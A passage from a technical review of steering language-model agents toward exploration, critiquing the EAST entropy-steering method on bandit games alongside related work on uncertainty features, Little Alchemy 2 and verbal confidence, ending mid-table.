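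A game with constant entropy therefore contributes nothing to the direction, whether the agent commits from the first round or stays evenly split for all 50. This means the agent's most persistent exploration has no influence on the direction meant to make it explore. An evenly split game still adds to Z and so makes u shorter, but a larger dose makes up for that.

### The length of the history as a rival explanation

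Anything else that changes as entropy falls also enters the vector. The prompt grows on every round, and the agent's entropy drops mostly in the first few. Suppose that it is evenly split for 5 rounds and has zero entropy for the other 45. Then

u = 0.9 × (average activation in rounds 1 to 5 − average activation in rounds 6 to 50)

This vector separates undecided from decided rounds and short histories from long ones equally well. If the activations in the two-round example had a third number that counted rounds, they would be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), and u would be (0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Adding u would make the agent's internal state more like that of an agent that is undecided and also earlier in the game.

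Steering could then succeed for the wrong reason. Making the activation at round 30 resemble one from round 3 might well bring back exploration, because agents explore in early rounds. Action entropy should rise whether the edit changed the agent's representation of uncertainty or only its representation of the round number.

The objection is an inference from the formula, not a published finding. Rahn and colleagues did not raise it, and their controls do not settle it. They compared the vector with a shuffled copy of itself, which tests whether any vector with the same entries would have the same effect. They also moved vectors between the button game and a version with slot machines, but in both versions the history grows as entropy falls. No later work seems to have tested EAST for this problem.

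The researcher could correct for the round number by subtracting the average activation for each round across all games, in addition to each game's average. The remaining differences would be between games in which the agent was more or less decided at the same round. This would take little compute, since Rahn and colleagues computed all the activations in one GPU-hour and calculating the vector from them is nearly instant. The main drawback is that entropy is close to zero in most late rounds, so the corrected vector would depend on fewer informative prompts.

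Work on other uncertainty signals suggests that output length is a serious confounder. Braun and colleagues found that reasoning models write longer outputs when they are wrong, so token count alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 68.6%, nearly as well as methods designed to detect them. When they compared only outputs of similar length, that figure fell to 52.4%. They also had Gemma 4 count "1, 2, 3" for up to 20,000 tokens before giving an unchanged answer to a simple question. Several standard uncertainty scores rose or fell steadily as the padding grew, while their own activation-based measure changed modestly and then levelled off. One could run the same test on the button agent by padding its history with irrelevant text and measuring how far the activation moves along u.

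The direction for switching between groups of animals is ambiguous in a related way. Leckie and colleagues found that activations moved steadily along it as a model named more animals from one group, and they compared this to brain activity that builds up before people switch. A direction that tracked only how many animals the model had named from that group would show the same build-up.

### Which token and which layer

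EAST takes activations from the last token of the prompt. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, provide evidence for this choice from other behaviours, such as mentioning cats, using many emoji or refusing. They injected all vectors in the same way and varied only the source of the activations. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time on average across three models, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over the text of an answer that displays it. In tasks such as giving a word's opposite, activations from just before the answer also steered far better than activations that included the answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful information concerns what the model is about to do.

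However, the agent writes a thought between the last prompt token and its choice. When the choice still depends on how that thought is worded, the activation at the end of the prompt can't encode the choice, but it may encode how uncertain the choice is, which is what EAST is meant to capture.

Ye and colleagues also improved their vectors by subtracting, for each prompt, the activation from a matched prompt that ended with the same question but lacked the instruction. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the success rate of averaged vectors to 86%, from 60% with ordinary contrasting prompts. EAST subtracts the game average for a similar purpose, but the match is looser because the average mixes short and long histories. For the button game, a closer match would be two written histories with the same number of rounds and the same presses, one with nearly equal scores and one with a clear winner. Subtracting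 one history's activation from the other's would hold length constant. The resulting direction would track uncertainty about the buttons, which may differ from action entropy, since an agent that commits regardless of the evidence might have zero action entropy in both histories.

The token or layer at which a probe detects uncertainty best is not necessarily the best one for steering. In the animal lists, the activation at the switch itself identified switches with an AUROC of 87%, against at most 72% for the activation just before it, but by then the new animal is already in the text. Leckie and colleagues sensibly steered with the earlier activation. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found across 50 behaviours that how well a vector separates the two groups does not predict how well it steers.

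The best layer also differs between studies. Rahn and colleagues tried different layers of Mixtral-8x7B and got the largest rise in entropy at layer 16, in the middle of the network. Braun and colleagues fixed their layer in advance at two thirds of the depth, because earlier work suggested that the last layers mostly encode the next token. It is safer to choose the layer and dose using one set of prompts and report results on another, because otherwise some of the apparent effect comes from picking the best of many attempts.

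### Uncertainty and being wrong

Models are wrong more often when they are unsure, so a vector built from entropy could partly track error. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate uncertainty from error with sparse autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities over the four answers. They counted questions in the lowest quarter of entropy as confident and those in the highest quarter as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

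They then compared each feature's activity on confident correct answers with its activity on two other groups. A feature more active on uncertain correct answers tracks uncertainty, because correctness is the same in both groups, and one more active on confident wrong answers tracks error, because confidence is the same. Patel and colleagues called features that passed only the first test "pure uncertainty", those that passed only the second "pure incorrectness", and those that passed both "confounded". Llama had 700 pure uncertainty features, 255 pure incorrectness features and 102 confounded features, and Gemma had 7,766, 3,778 and 934, respectively. The activity of the strongest pure uncertainty features differed between groups by more than six standard deviations, while no feature of the other two kinds differed by as much as 0.8.

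To see what the features do, the researchers removed them from the activation at the final token and let the model answer. They tested up to five features of each kind per layer.

Removing a single pure uncertainty feature cut accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma, both in late layers. Patel and colleagues tested 160 features in Llama and set aside those whose removal hurt accuracy. Removing the remaining 63 lowered entropy by 0.38 and hardly changed accuracy.

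Removing pure incorrectness features one at a time changed accuracy by an average of only 0.03 points in Llama and 0.01 in Gemma. The activations contain information about the error, but the model's answer does not seem to depend on it.

The researchers used half of the questions to select confounded features whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy, and the other half to test removing them all at once. Removing 55 of these features from Llama cut entropy from 0.82 to 0.21 and raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%. Removing the same number of random features, selected in the same way, changed neither entropy nor accuracy much. In Gemma, entropy fell from 0.53 to 0.28 and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. This accuracy gain is about 14 questions out of 7,000 and may be chance. Llama's gain is more convincing because removing the same features also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points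 on two other question sets.

The most useful result for steering came when Patel and colleagues changed their selection rule to choose confounded features only for lowering entropy. Removing these features lowered Llama's entropy by about as much as before, but accuracy dropped by 10.8 points and the model became much surer of wrong answers. A fall in entropy alone is therefore no evidence that an edit improved the model's judgement, and a rise in an agent's action entropy should not be treated as such evidence either.

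The division into three categories is tentative. A feature counts as pure when one of two tests misses the significance threshold, but it may still be related to the other quantity. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features stayed in that category, and most of the others became confounded. Removing a feature may also have no effect because other features carry the same information. A feature whose removal ruins accuracy clearly matters, but it could represent question difficulty or the answer itself.

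Patel and colleagues also used three confounded features from layer 18, without editing them, to predict whether Llama's answer was right. The AUROC was 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 from output entropy alone. When they withheld answers that this predictor rated below 60% likely to be right, accuracy rose from 62% on all questions to 81% on the 53% that remained. When they gave the model an "I don't know" option instead, it answered 91% of the questions and got 64% of those right. The model evidently made little use of the information about its own reliability that a simple predictor could extract.

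EAST avoids part of this problem because its buttons are equally good, so the vector cannot include a contrast between right and wrong presses. In games with unequal buttons it could, and a researcher building the vector there would need to divide the rounds by both confidence and correctness, as Patel and colleagues did.

### Uncertainty by cause

Different causes of uncertainty can call for different actions. For example, an agent should ask for clarification of an ambiguous instruction, but press an unfamiliar button to learn what it does. Braun and colleagues built a separate direction for each of four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence, and general uncertainty.

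The researchers derived their directions from words, without using examples of uncertain behaviour. They began with the Jacobian lens, a recent technique that estimates how a small change in a layer's activation affects the model's final activations, averaged over many ordinary texts. This let them assign every word in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. They took 61 published words for doubt and 348 for certainty and sorted both lists into the four kinds. For missing information, the doubt words include "unknown" and "unexplained". For each kind, they subtracted the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction. They then adjusted the four resulting directions to be at right angles to each other. These directions span a four-dimensional space called the U-Space.

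The method detects wrong answers somewhat better than competing methods. Braun and colleagues measured how far the activation at the end of the model's reasoning pointed towards the four directions and multiplied this by the average next-token entropy. Among outputs of similar length, the product predicted errors with an AUROC of 68% in Gemma 4, 71% in Qwen3.5 and 68% in Magistral, compared with 66%, 69% and 63% for entropy alone. The score did just as well on the 77% of Gemma's reasoning traces that contained none of the 61 doubtful words, so it does not depend on the model writing them.

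It is less clear whether the model itself separates the four kinds, because the construction of the U-Space forces their directions to be at right angles. The matched prompt pairs are better evidence. Braun and colleagues took the difference of means over 12 pairs for each kind in Qwen3.5 and looked up the words closest to each direction. These included "ambiguous" for ambiguity, "controversial" for conflicting evidence, and words for "cannot" and "unable" in several languages for missing information. These three directions had cosines of 0.51 to 0.65 with each other, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, so they overlap considerably. The pairs for general uncertainty contained implausible facts, such as a kitten that weighs 9 kilograms, and the closest words included "dubious", "suspicious" and "prank", so this direction is closer to disbelief than to a lack of knowledge.

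Braun and colleagues then steered Qwen3.5 along each of the four directions. They edited layers 32 to 54 of 64, with each edit sized at 3% to 17% of the activation's length. In one set of examples, they turned off the model's reasoning and edited the activations only while it processed a simple question. In another, they steered along the ambiguity direction for 50 tokens in the middle of its reasoning. The steered model's responses became hesitant and less confident, even on easy questions.

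This shows that the directions can influence what the model writes, but the evidence consists of selected examples. Braun and colleagues gave no success rates and no comparison with random directions of the same strength, so it is unclear how reliably each direction produces its own kind of doubt. The directions are also defined by the words they promote, so adding them to an agent should mainly be expected to produce doubtful language, and may not change its actions. The missing-information direction is the natural candidate for encouraging directed exploration, but it is unknown whether it would make the agent return to Button 2.

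### Alternatives the model did not take

Action entropy describes what a model might have done on the same prompt. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, asked whether a model's activations represent such alternatives while it writes. They used Llama-3.2 3B on multiple-choice problems that it answered inconsistently. At each token of a written solution, they substituted other likely tokens, let the model finish from there many times, and recorded the final answers. This gives a probability for each possible answer at every point in the text, but it requires generating millions of tokens for one solution.

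In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit. The model correctly worked out that the book cost 25, but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss" and answered with a 3% loss. The right answer was still quite likely until the model wrote "loss", after which it had almost no chance.

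Zur and colleagues built a steering vector for the right answer from 500 solutions that reached it and 500 that did not. In one solution, adding the vector worked fairly often until the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across the tokens of that solution, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the answer's probability without steering, both on logarithmic scales, and the average correlation over four problems was 0.64. Four hand-picked problems and one small model are thin evidence, but it is plausible that an edit works best while the model could still reach different answers.

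They also trained linear probes on ten problems to predict the answer probabilities from a single activation. The prediction error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.11 with Llama's own activations, 0.19 with those of another model, Gemma-2 2B, given the same text, and 1.53 for a guess that gave every answer the same probability. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, and Llama's own activations added some more. The errors may be lower than they would be on new solutions, because the training and test tokens came from the same solutions and neighbouring tokens often have nearly the same answer probabilities. This affects the comparison between the two models less, but Gemma is the smaller model, and its higher error may only mean that it represents the text less well.

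For the button agent, a probe of this kind could estimate action entropy from one activation instead of 25 completions. The steering result is less encouraging, because if the agent's late choices are already settled at the end of the prompt, a vector that favoured Button 2 might have little effect once the agent has stopped exploring. However, EAST pushes towards indecision instead of a particular button, and it did raise action entropy on prompts drawn from random rounds, so steering can still affect at least some choices the agent has already committed to.

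## Adding the direction and watching the agent's choices

The researcher adds the vector while the agent decides on its next press, then compares the agent's choices with the baseline. Rahn and colleagues did this first on single prompts and then in whole games. The agent spread its choices more widely in both, but the researchers did not report whether it earned more points.

### The edit, token by token

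Rahn and colleagues add βu, with a dose β of 2, to the output of layer 16 of Mixtral-8x7B at the last token of each turn's prompt. They make the same addition at each new token as the model writes its thought, until it has named a button. The earlier tokens of the prompt keep their ordinary activations.

Edited activations stay edited until the agent carries out its action. Rahn and colleagues don't explain why, but the reason may lie in how transformers generate text. The model stores each layer's results for earlier tokens because attention uses them for every new token. Restoring the original values would mean recomputing the later layers for the whole thought each time. It would also weaken the edit, since only the newest token would carry the vector. If the edits stay, attention at the fiftieth token of a thought uses about fifty edited activations.

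The edits stop after each press, but the thought and score produced under steering stay in the prompt as plain text, and the agent reads them on the next turn. Results from whole games therefore combine the vector's direct effect with the effect of a more hesitant history. Tests on single prompts from unsteered games isolate the direct effect.

A dose of 2 may be larger than it sounds. In the idealised game where the agent is evenly split for 5 rounds and fully decided for the other 45, u is 0.9 times the difference between the average undecided and decided activations, so a dose of 2 shifts the activation by 1.8 times that difference. This would move a committed agent well past its usual undecided state, and it would shift an already undecided agent by the same amount. The length of u depends on the games used to build it, so the same dose can be a small shift in one study and a large one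 in another. Leckie and colleagues avoided this by setting the dose as a fraction of the average activation length. They used one half for four models and one tenth for Qwen2.5-7B, which steering easily disrupted.

### Action entropy on single prompts

For the main test, Rahn and colleagues took 100 prompts from random rounds of games whose two buttons had averages of 95 and 105 or 99 and 101, in both orders. They had built the vector from games with equal buttons, so it wasn't derived from any of the test settings. They sampled 15 completions per prompt at each steering strength and recorded the average action entropy and the share of completions that named a valid button.

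Unlike a higher temperature, a higher dose raised entropy substantially over a wide range of doses before the share of valid completions fell. Rahn and colleagues plotted these results alongside the maximum possible entropy, ln 2 (about 0.69), but did not give the values in the text.

With so few completions, the measured entropy is a little too low. An agent that flipped a fair coin would average about 0.66 over 15 completions. Rahn and colleagues left out invalid completions, and if only seven valid ones remained, the same agent would average 0.61. This error makes EAST's effect look smaller, so it cannot explain the rise.

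However, an agent could reach the ceiling on every prompt only by choosing at random, so the ceiling is not a sensible target. Late in the games with a 10-point gap, a good agent's entropy would often be close to zero. The average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. An average of 0.35 could mean that the agent had an 11% chance of changing buttons on every prompt, or that it was evenly split on half the prompts and had no chance of changing on the other half. Only the second pattern could be selective, and a researcher would have to check whether the evenly split prompts were the ones with weak evidence.

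The effect peaked in the middle layers at every strength Rahn and colleagues tried. They built each layer's vector from that layer's activations and added it back at the same layer, so the peak could mean either that the middle layers contain the clearest signal of indecision or that additions there influence the choice most.

Leckie and colleagues found that the best layer depends on what the vector represents. Besides their general direction for switching, they built two kinds of vector to steer a model listing animals toward a chosen category. Vectors that averaged the directions for individual animal names tended to have more effect in later layers, up to the last ones tested. Vectors that used the direction for a category label, such as "water", worked best in the middle or fairly late layers of most models. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the animal-name vectors moved the next animal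 into the chosen category up to 68% of the time, at layer 40, and the label vectors up to 45%, at layer 32. EAST's peak in the middle layers fits a signal more abstract than the name of a button, but this is only an analogy.

### Slot machines, DBRX and newer models

Rahn and colleagues also rewrote the game with slot machines in place of buttons and dollars in place of points. They built a vector from each version and tested each on both, using prompts from games with equal averages. Each vector raised action entropy in both versions.

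This rules out a vector tied to the word "button", but the two prompts are otherwise nearly identical. Both offer two numbered options, give the same advice to explore, and ask for a thought followed by an action. Neither prompt's option names hint at which option is better, though names in real tasks often do. Austin and colleagues found that meaningful names distort exploration. In their test, they wrote the first turn themselves, so that the agent had already chosen the option with the more attractive name, and measured how often it tried another option next. Running EAST on that test would show whether the vector can overcome a preference that comes from the model's training instead of from earlier scores.

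The results on DBRX were similar. Steering raised its action entropy considerably before the share of valid completions changed much. This was an easier test, because the 100 prompts came from games with equal buttons, the same setting used to derive the vector. Rahn and colleagues reported steering results for DBRX only on these prompts, not on whole games.

Mixtral-8x7B and DBRX were current when the study appeared in 2024, but both are now well behind newer models. No one seems to have published a replication of EAST on a newer model. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) cites EAST among earlier ways to make agents explore but does not test it.

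The closest attempt on another model, reported by Cohen, Malhotra and Hayes in *Can LLMs Understand Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks?*, failed. They gave Llama 3 8B histories of a five-button game in which an algorithm had chosen either greedily, for the highest observed average, or anti-greedily. In some layers, a simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of history with over 90% accuracy. But when they steered with the average difference between the two groups of activations, the model's greediness barely changed. Two differences from EAST might explain this. They took their vector from the token that named the chosen colour, while EAST's comes from the moment before the decision. They also contrasted histories written by an algorithm, while EAST contrasts the model's own decided and undecided states.

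Leckie and colleagues had more success with their switching direction, which changed how often each of the five models they tested moved from one group of animals to another. The size of the effect varied a lot by model and layer, and pushing towards switching worked more consistently than pushing against it. All five models have 9 billion parameters or fewer and come from families released in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. The animal-naming task also involves no rewards.

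### More exploration or better exploration

Over whole games, the steered agent was much less likely to settle early on one button, whether the buttons' averages were 95 and 105, 99 and 101, or equal. Rahn and colleagues describe this as effectively guiding the agent towards exploration. They don't report reward or regret, although they could easily have calculated regret from their record of every press.

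The missing figure matters because the same rise in entropy can help or hurt, depending on how the agent uses what it learns. Suppose an agent presses each of two buttons once and settles on the one that scored higher. Steering then makes it press the other button in one round out of five, chosen at random, which raises its action entropy from 0 to 0.50. If the buttons average 95 and 105 points, the unsteered agent loses an average of 125 points over 50 rounds compared with always pressing the better button. The steered agent loses 175 if it never changes its favourite. Even if it knew which button was better from the third round on, it would lose 106, because it would still press the worse button a fifth of the time. The best simple plan, pressing each button five times and then committing to one, loses 73.

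One printed game suggests that the steered agent did not always use its history well. Both buttons had a true average of 100, and the agent was still comparing them when the printed part ended. Its first press of Button 1 had scored 127.07, but several rounds later it wrote that Button 1 "has never so far given me an extremely high score" and had not come close to Button 2's best, which was 119.97. This is a single game, and unsteered agents misread their histories too. Still, the agent kept exploring partly because of a mistake, and action entropy does not distinguish that from exploring for a good reason.

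It is also unclear whether the vector produces directed or random exploration. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language model agents explore only by varying their output. In their example, an agent studying a new material could generate many hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would instead predict the result of each possible experiment under competing hypotheses, run the most informative one, and update its hypotheses before choosing again. EAST adds the same vector whatever the agent has learned, so the vector cannot depend on which action is most informative. Adding it could still prompt the model to work that out in its thought. No one has tested this, but the Horizon Task would be a suitable test.

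The two-button game would hardly show the difference between random and careful exploration, because both collect almost the same amount of information when there are only two options. An agent that splits 48 presses evenly between the buttons measures the gap with a standard error of 2.89 points. An agent that flips a coin might press one button 27 times and the other 21 times, which gives a standard error of 2.91. Random exploration can waste nearly every attempt when there are hundreds of options.

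To choose informative actions, an agent may need better information about what is unknown, which a general push towards indecision does not supply. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, a reasoning model's stated intent to explore had little relation to its choices. The model did better with a tool that estimated uncertainty, and its stated intent then became positively related to all three measures of exploration.

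### A dose that falls as evidence accumulates

Rahn and colleagues added the direction with the same strength from round 1 to round 50. A constant strength pushes the agent towards indecision even when it no longer needs evidence, so the lost reward keeps growing. An agent that makes a random exploratory press with probability 0.2 in each round makes an average of 10 such presses in 50 rounds and 100 in 500. If the probability is instead 1/t in round t, the averages are 4.5 and 6.8.

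Gurjar and colleagues provide some evidence on schedules, though not for activation steering. They ran Llama-3.1 8B for 500 rounds on a bandit task with rewards of 0 or 1, both at fixed temperatures and with a temperature that fell from 2 to 0. Their method, DORA, has the model generate several candidate actions, scores them by the model's probabilities, and samples one. It starts by choosing almost evenly among the candidates, then increasingly favours the one with the highest score.

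| Method | Regret over 500 rounds | Share of choices on the best option | Runs that never chose the best option in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 or 0.7 | 90.0 | 10% | 90% |
| Temperature 1 | 86.9 | 13% | 85% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 68% | 0% |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 37.2 | 70% | 0% |
| DORA, with its schedule | 28.7 | 70% | 0% |
| UCB | 17.6 | 82% | 1% |

The falling temperature did no better than a fixed temperature of 1.5, so a schedule alone does not guarantee an improvement. DORA did better than both, but it differs from them in more than its schedule. The language model's figures are averages over only 20 runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Unlike Mixtral-8x7B, this model explored more at a high temperature, but it also produced more invalid actions.

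A schedule based on the round number also cannot suit every game, because close averages take far more presses to tell apart than distant ones. It would make more sense to tie the dose to the evidence. If P is the probability that the leading button really is better, one could set

β = 2β₀(1 − P)

where β₀ is the full dose. With no evidence, P is 0.5 and the agent gets the full dose. In the unsteered game where the agent declared itself convinced after eight presses, P was about 0.8, so the dose would still have been 40% of the maximum. Once the gap reaches two standard errors, the dose falls to about 5%. If the agent had kept pressing only Button 1, the standard error of the difference could not have fallen below 7 points, because Button 2's average would still have rested on two presses. That would usually keep the dose well above zero until the agent went back to Button 2.

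No published study seems to have tried such a rule with EAST. Its drawback is that a program that can calculate P in a bandit game can also choose the button itself. In the tasks where steering would be most useful, such as searching files or web pages, there is no simple formula for P, so the dose would have to depend on a signal inside the model.

Two recent methods use internal signals to decide when to steer, although neither has been tested on exploration. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, start from the observation that a constant push at every token makes text less fluent, partly because many tokens already fit the desired behaviour. At each token, they measure how far the activation falls short of a target level along the steering direction. They then steer with probability

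p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

limited to values between 0 and 1, where e is the current shortfall, ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, and the other terms are constants. In tests on behaviours such as toxicity, this rule and a simpler one that used only the current token changed behaviour more than other rules that steered the same share of tokens, and preserved fluency better.

For the button agent, this kind of feedback would prevent unnecessary steering in early rounds, when the agent is already undecided. But with a fixed target level, the rule would also steer the agent toward indecision in round 40, no matter how clear the scores were by then, so the target would have to fall as evidence accumulates.

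The other method, in *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026), steers a model's reasoning at tokens selected by next-token entropy. Next-token entropy is a poor guide to when to steer the button agent, because the agent can still be uncertain about its wording long after it has settled on a choice.

### Little Alchemy 2

In the game Little Alchemy 2, trying more things is not enough. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time. All ten possible pairs of these four work, but only 3,452 (1.3%) of the 259,560 possible pairs of the game's 720 elements do.

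Pan and colleagues gave four language models 500 attempts per game. The prompt included the rules, the current elements and all earlier attempts. They compared the models' results with data from 29,493 people.

| Player | Average number of elements discovered in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Among these older models, the reasoning model o1 found more than four times as many elements as people did, while the other three found fewer than people did. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human level.

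To see how the players chose, Pan and colleagues gave every element two values. Uncertainty is

U = √(log T / (n + 1))

where T is the number of attempts so far and n is how often the player has used the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element has a value of 2.15 and one used nine times has 0.68. The formula resembles UCB's bonus for ignorance, and it measures how rarely an element has been used, not how unsure the model is about it.

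Empowerment measures how many further discoveries an element is likely to open up. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so "human" has much more empowerment. For a combination of A and B,

E(A, B) = P(A and B combine) × Σ P(the result is i) E(i)

where the sum runs over all 720 elements. The estimates came from a neural network in an earlier study of human players, and Pan and colleagues adjusted them as attempts succeeded or failed.

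The researchers then used both values to predict which elements each player chose. People favoured elements with high empowerment, and o1 did so even more strongly. The other three models relied mainly on uncertainty, and empowerment had almost no influence on their choices. Raising the temperature made them favour rarely used elements more, but did not detectably change their use of empowerment. They repeated fewer failed combinations, but most of the new ones they tried also failed, and their discoveries rose only moderately. An edit that only made choices more varied might well have the same limited effect.

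Pan and colleagues next looked for representations of uncertainty and empowerment inside Llama 3.1 70B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations for the available elements at each layer and picked the feature that correlated most strongly with each value. The best feature for uncertainty was in layer 2 of 80 (correlation 0.73), and the best for empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The feature that best predicted whether the model would choose an element was in layer 1. They conclude that the model "thinks too fast", settling on a choice before it has processed empowerment.

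That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A feature in layer 1 may predict choices because the model tends to pick certain kinds of words, even if it makes no decision in that layer. The model can also compute how often an element appears in the history much more easily than what the element might lead to, so we would expect the count to appear in an earlier layer anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest features for uncertainty, choice and empowerment were in layers 7, 15 and 22, so choice came well after uncertainty.

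The researchers also edited the features in the 70B model. Setting the empowerment feature to zero made the model rely on empowerment even less, which is evidence that the feature contributes to that strategy. Setting the uncertainty feature to zero made most attempts invalid and left too few valid ones to analyse. The model evidently needs something in that feature to play, but this result doesn't show whether the feature drives exploration.

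The autoencoder may be part of the problem. It had only 8,192 features, the same as the number of values in the activation, and a very light penalty for using many features at once, because heavier penalties spoiled the reconstruction. Its features could easily mix uncertainty with other information, such as which elements are available. Removing an unrelated feature from layer 2 would help show whether the layer is simply fragile.

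The 8B model gave almost the opposite result. Removing its empowerment feature had little effect, while removing its uncertainty feature greatly reduced its preference for rarely used elements. This is the study's best evidence that an internal signal of uncertainty affects exploration. However, the model also discovered far fewer elements without the uncertainty feature, so it may have lost some general ability to follow the game.

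Strengthening the features did not help the 70B model either. Even small changes to the uncertainty feature severely disrupted its play. Multiplying the empowerment feature by 1.5 left performance close to its original level, and the other multipliers Pan and colleagues tried made it worse. Unlike Rahn and colleagues, they measured whether their edits improved exploration, and none of the edits increased the number of discoveries.

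## Testing whether stated confidence changes

An agent steered with EAST switches buttons more often and also writes as though it were less sure. The change in its writing needs separate measurements, because "less sure" can refer to three things. Tone is how often the text contains hedging words such as "might" or "perhaps". Reported confidence is the number or label the model gives when asked how confident it is. Calibration is how closely reported confidence matches accuracy. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, under which a calibrated model that reports 45% confidence should be right 45 times out of 100.

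An edit can change a model's tone, how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy, or how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, without changing the other two. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and reports 90% confidence every time. An edit that adds "perhaps" to every answer changes only the tone. An edit that lowers every report to 60% closes the 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy, but the reports are still the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore use two measures. Expected calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. In this example, it falls from 30 points to zero. AUROC, which measures how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones, stays at 50%.

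### The words in the steered agent's thoughts

Rahn and colleagues published two thoughts that Mixtral-8x7B wrote from the same prompt, one without steering and one with it. In the unsteered thought, the agent writes that the latest score "further justifies my confidence in Button 2" and presses Button 2 again. In the steered thought, it notes "still significant variability in Button 2's results" and presses Button 1 to help it decide whether to explore further. The difference can't come from the history, which is the same in both cases. But this is a single pair picked as an illustration, and an unsteered model also sometimes writes a hesitant thought.

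For a broader comparison, they collected the agent's thoughts from 30 games with steering and 30 without, up to 1,500 thoughts in each set. They removed common English words and ranked the rest by the ratio of their frequencies in the two sets. The words most typical of the unsteered agent included "reaffirms", "reinforces", "superior" and "maximize", while those of the steered agent included "variance", "volatile", "uncertainty" and "recalculate".

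This is weak evidence about what the agent believes. The table gives no counts, and a ratio favours rare words, so a word that goes from one use to six outranks one that goes from 300 to 600. This may be why the steered list also contains "hand", "couple" and "moving". The steered agent also pressed both buttons more, which gave it more comparisons to write about. An agent forced to alternate between buttons might also use "comparing" and "trials" more often without being less confident. "Variance" and "volatility" describe noise in the scores, and an agent can mention that noise and still be certain which button is better.

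Hedging words are imprecise even when people use them. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, and others in which speakers hedged out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher status. When they tested five commercial language models, how the models used such expressions depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. In some cases confident and hesitant wording matched right and wrong answers perfectly, and in others the relationship was reversed.

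A fairer test of tone would give the steered and unsteered models the same histories and have a judge rate how sure each thought sounds, without knowing which model wrote it. Rahn and colleagues never asked the agent for a confidence level, so their evidence is only about tone.

### A direction for expressed uncertainty

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to score how much uncertainty three smaller models expressed in their answers to factual questions. The score is one minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth". For each smaller model, the researchers computed a vector as the difference between its mean activations at the end of the questions it answered most hesitantly and at the end of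 those it answered most firmly.

Adding this vector made all three models' answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound more sure. A vector built from one set of questions also worked on two other sets. So one direction is enough to control how unsure these models sound, although other directions might also work.

How uncertain the model sounded was only loosely related to how much its answers varied. Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy over the groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between this entropy and expressed uncertainty was 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on three sets of questions. Refusals probably explain part of the lowest figure, because a model that always replies "I don't know" sounds very unsure but its answers don't vary.

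The researchers then used the vector to match the model's tone to this entropy. When they detected a likely false answer, they steered with a strength equal to the gap between the two measures. Averaged over the three sets, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses. The edit changed what the model answered as well as its tone. Of the 10.1-point drop, 3.4 points were wrong answers that the model now hedged. The other 6.7 points came from giving fewer wrong answers, because the model declined to answer 8.8 points more often. It also gave 2.1 points fewer correct answers.

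Any disturbance to the activations may produce part of the improvement. On one set of questions, random vectors of the same strength cut confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as low as the 19.0% with the real vector. The real vector had a clearer advantage on the other two sets. On one of them, random vectors cut confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the real vector cut them to 26.2%.

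### One edit, three ways to express doubt

Tone, refusals and numerical reports can respond very differently to the same edit. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be there. The model had to complete a sentence with a verb such as "is" or "might", give an answer with "I don't know" as an option, or rate its confidence from 1 to 5. On the 300 stories that left the answer uncertain, it was wrongly certain 14% of the time with verbs, 27% with the "I don't know" option and 80% with scores.

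The researchers looked for uncertainty features using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the output of a layer's MLP from its input, through a few active features. They looked for features that were more active in the open stories and made "might" or "could" more likely as the next token. They then strengthened the top 20 on stories where the model had been wrongly certain.

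| How the model expresses doubt | Errors corrected at three times normal strength |
|---|---|
| A verb such as "might" | about 32 of 34 |
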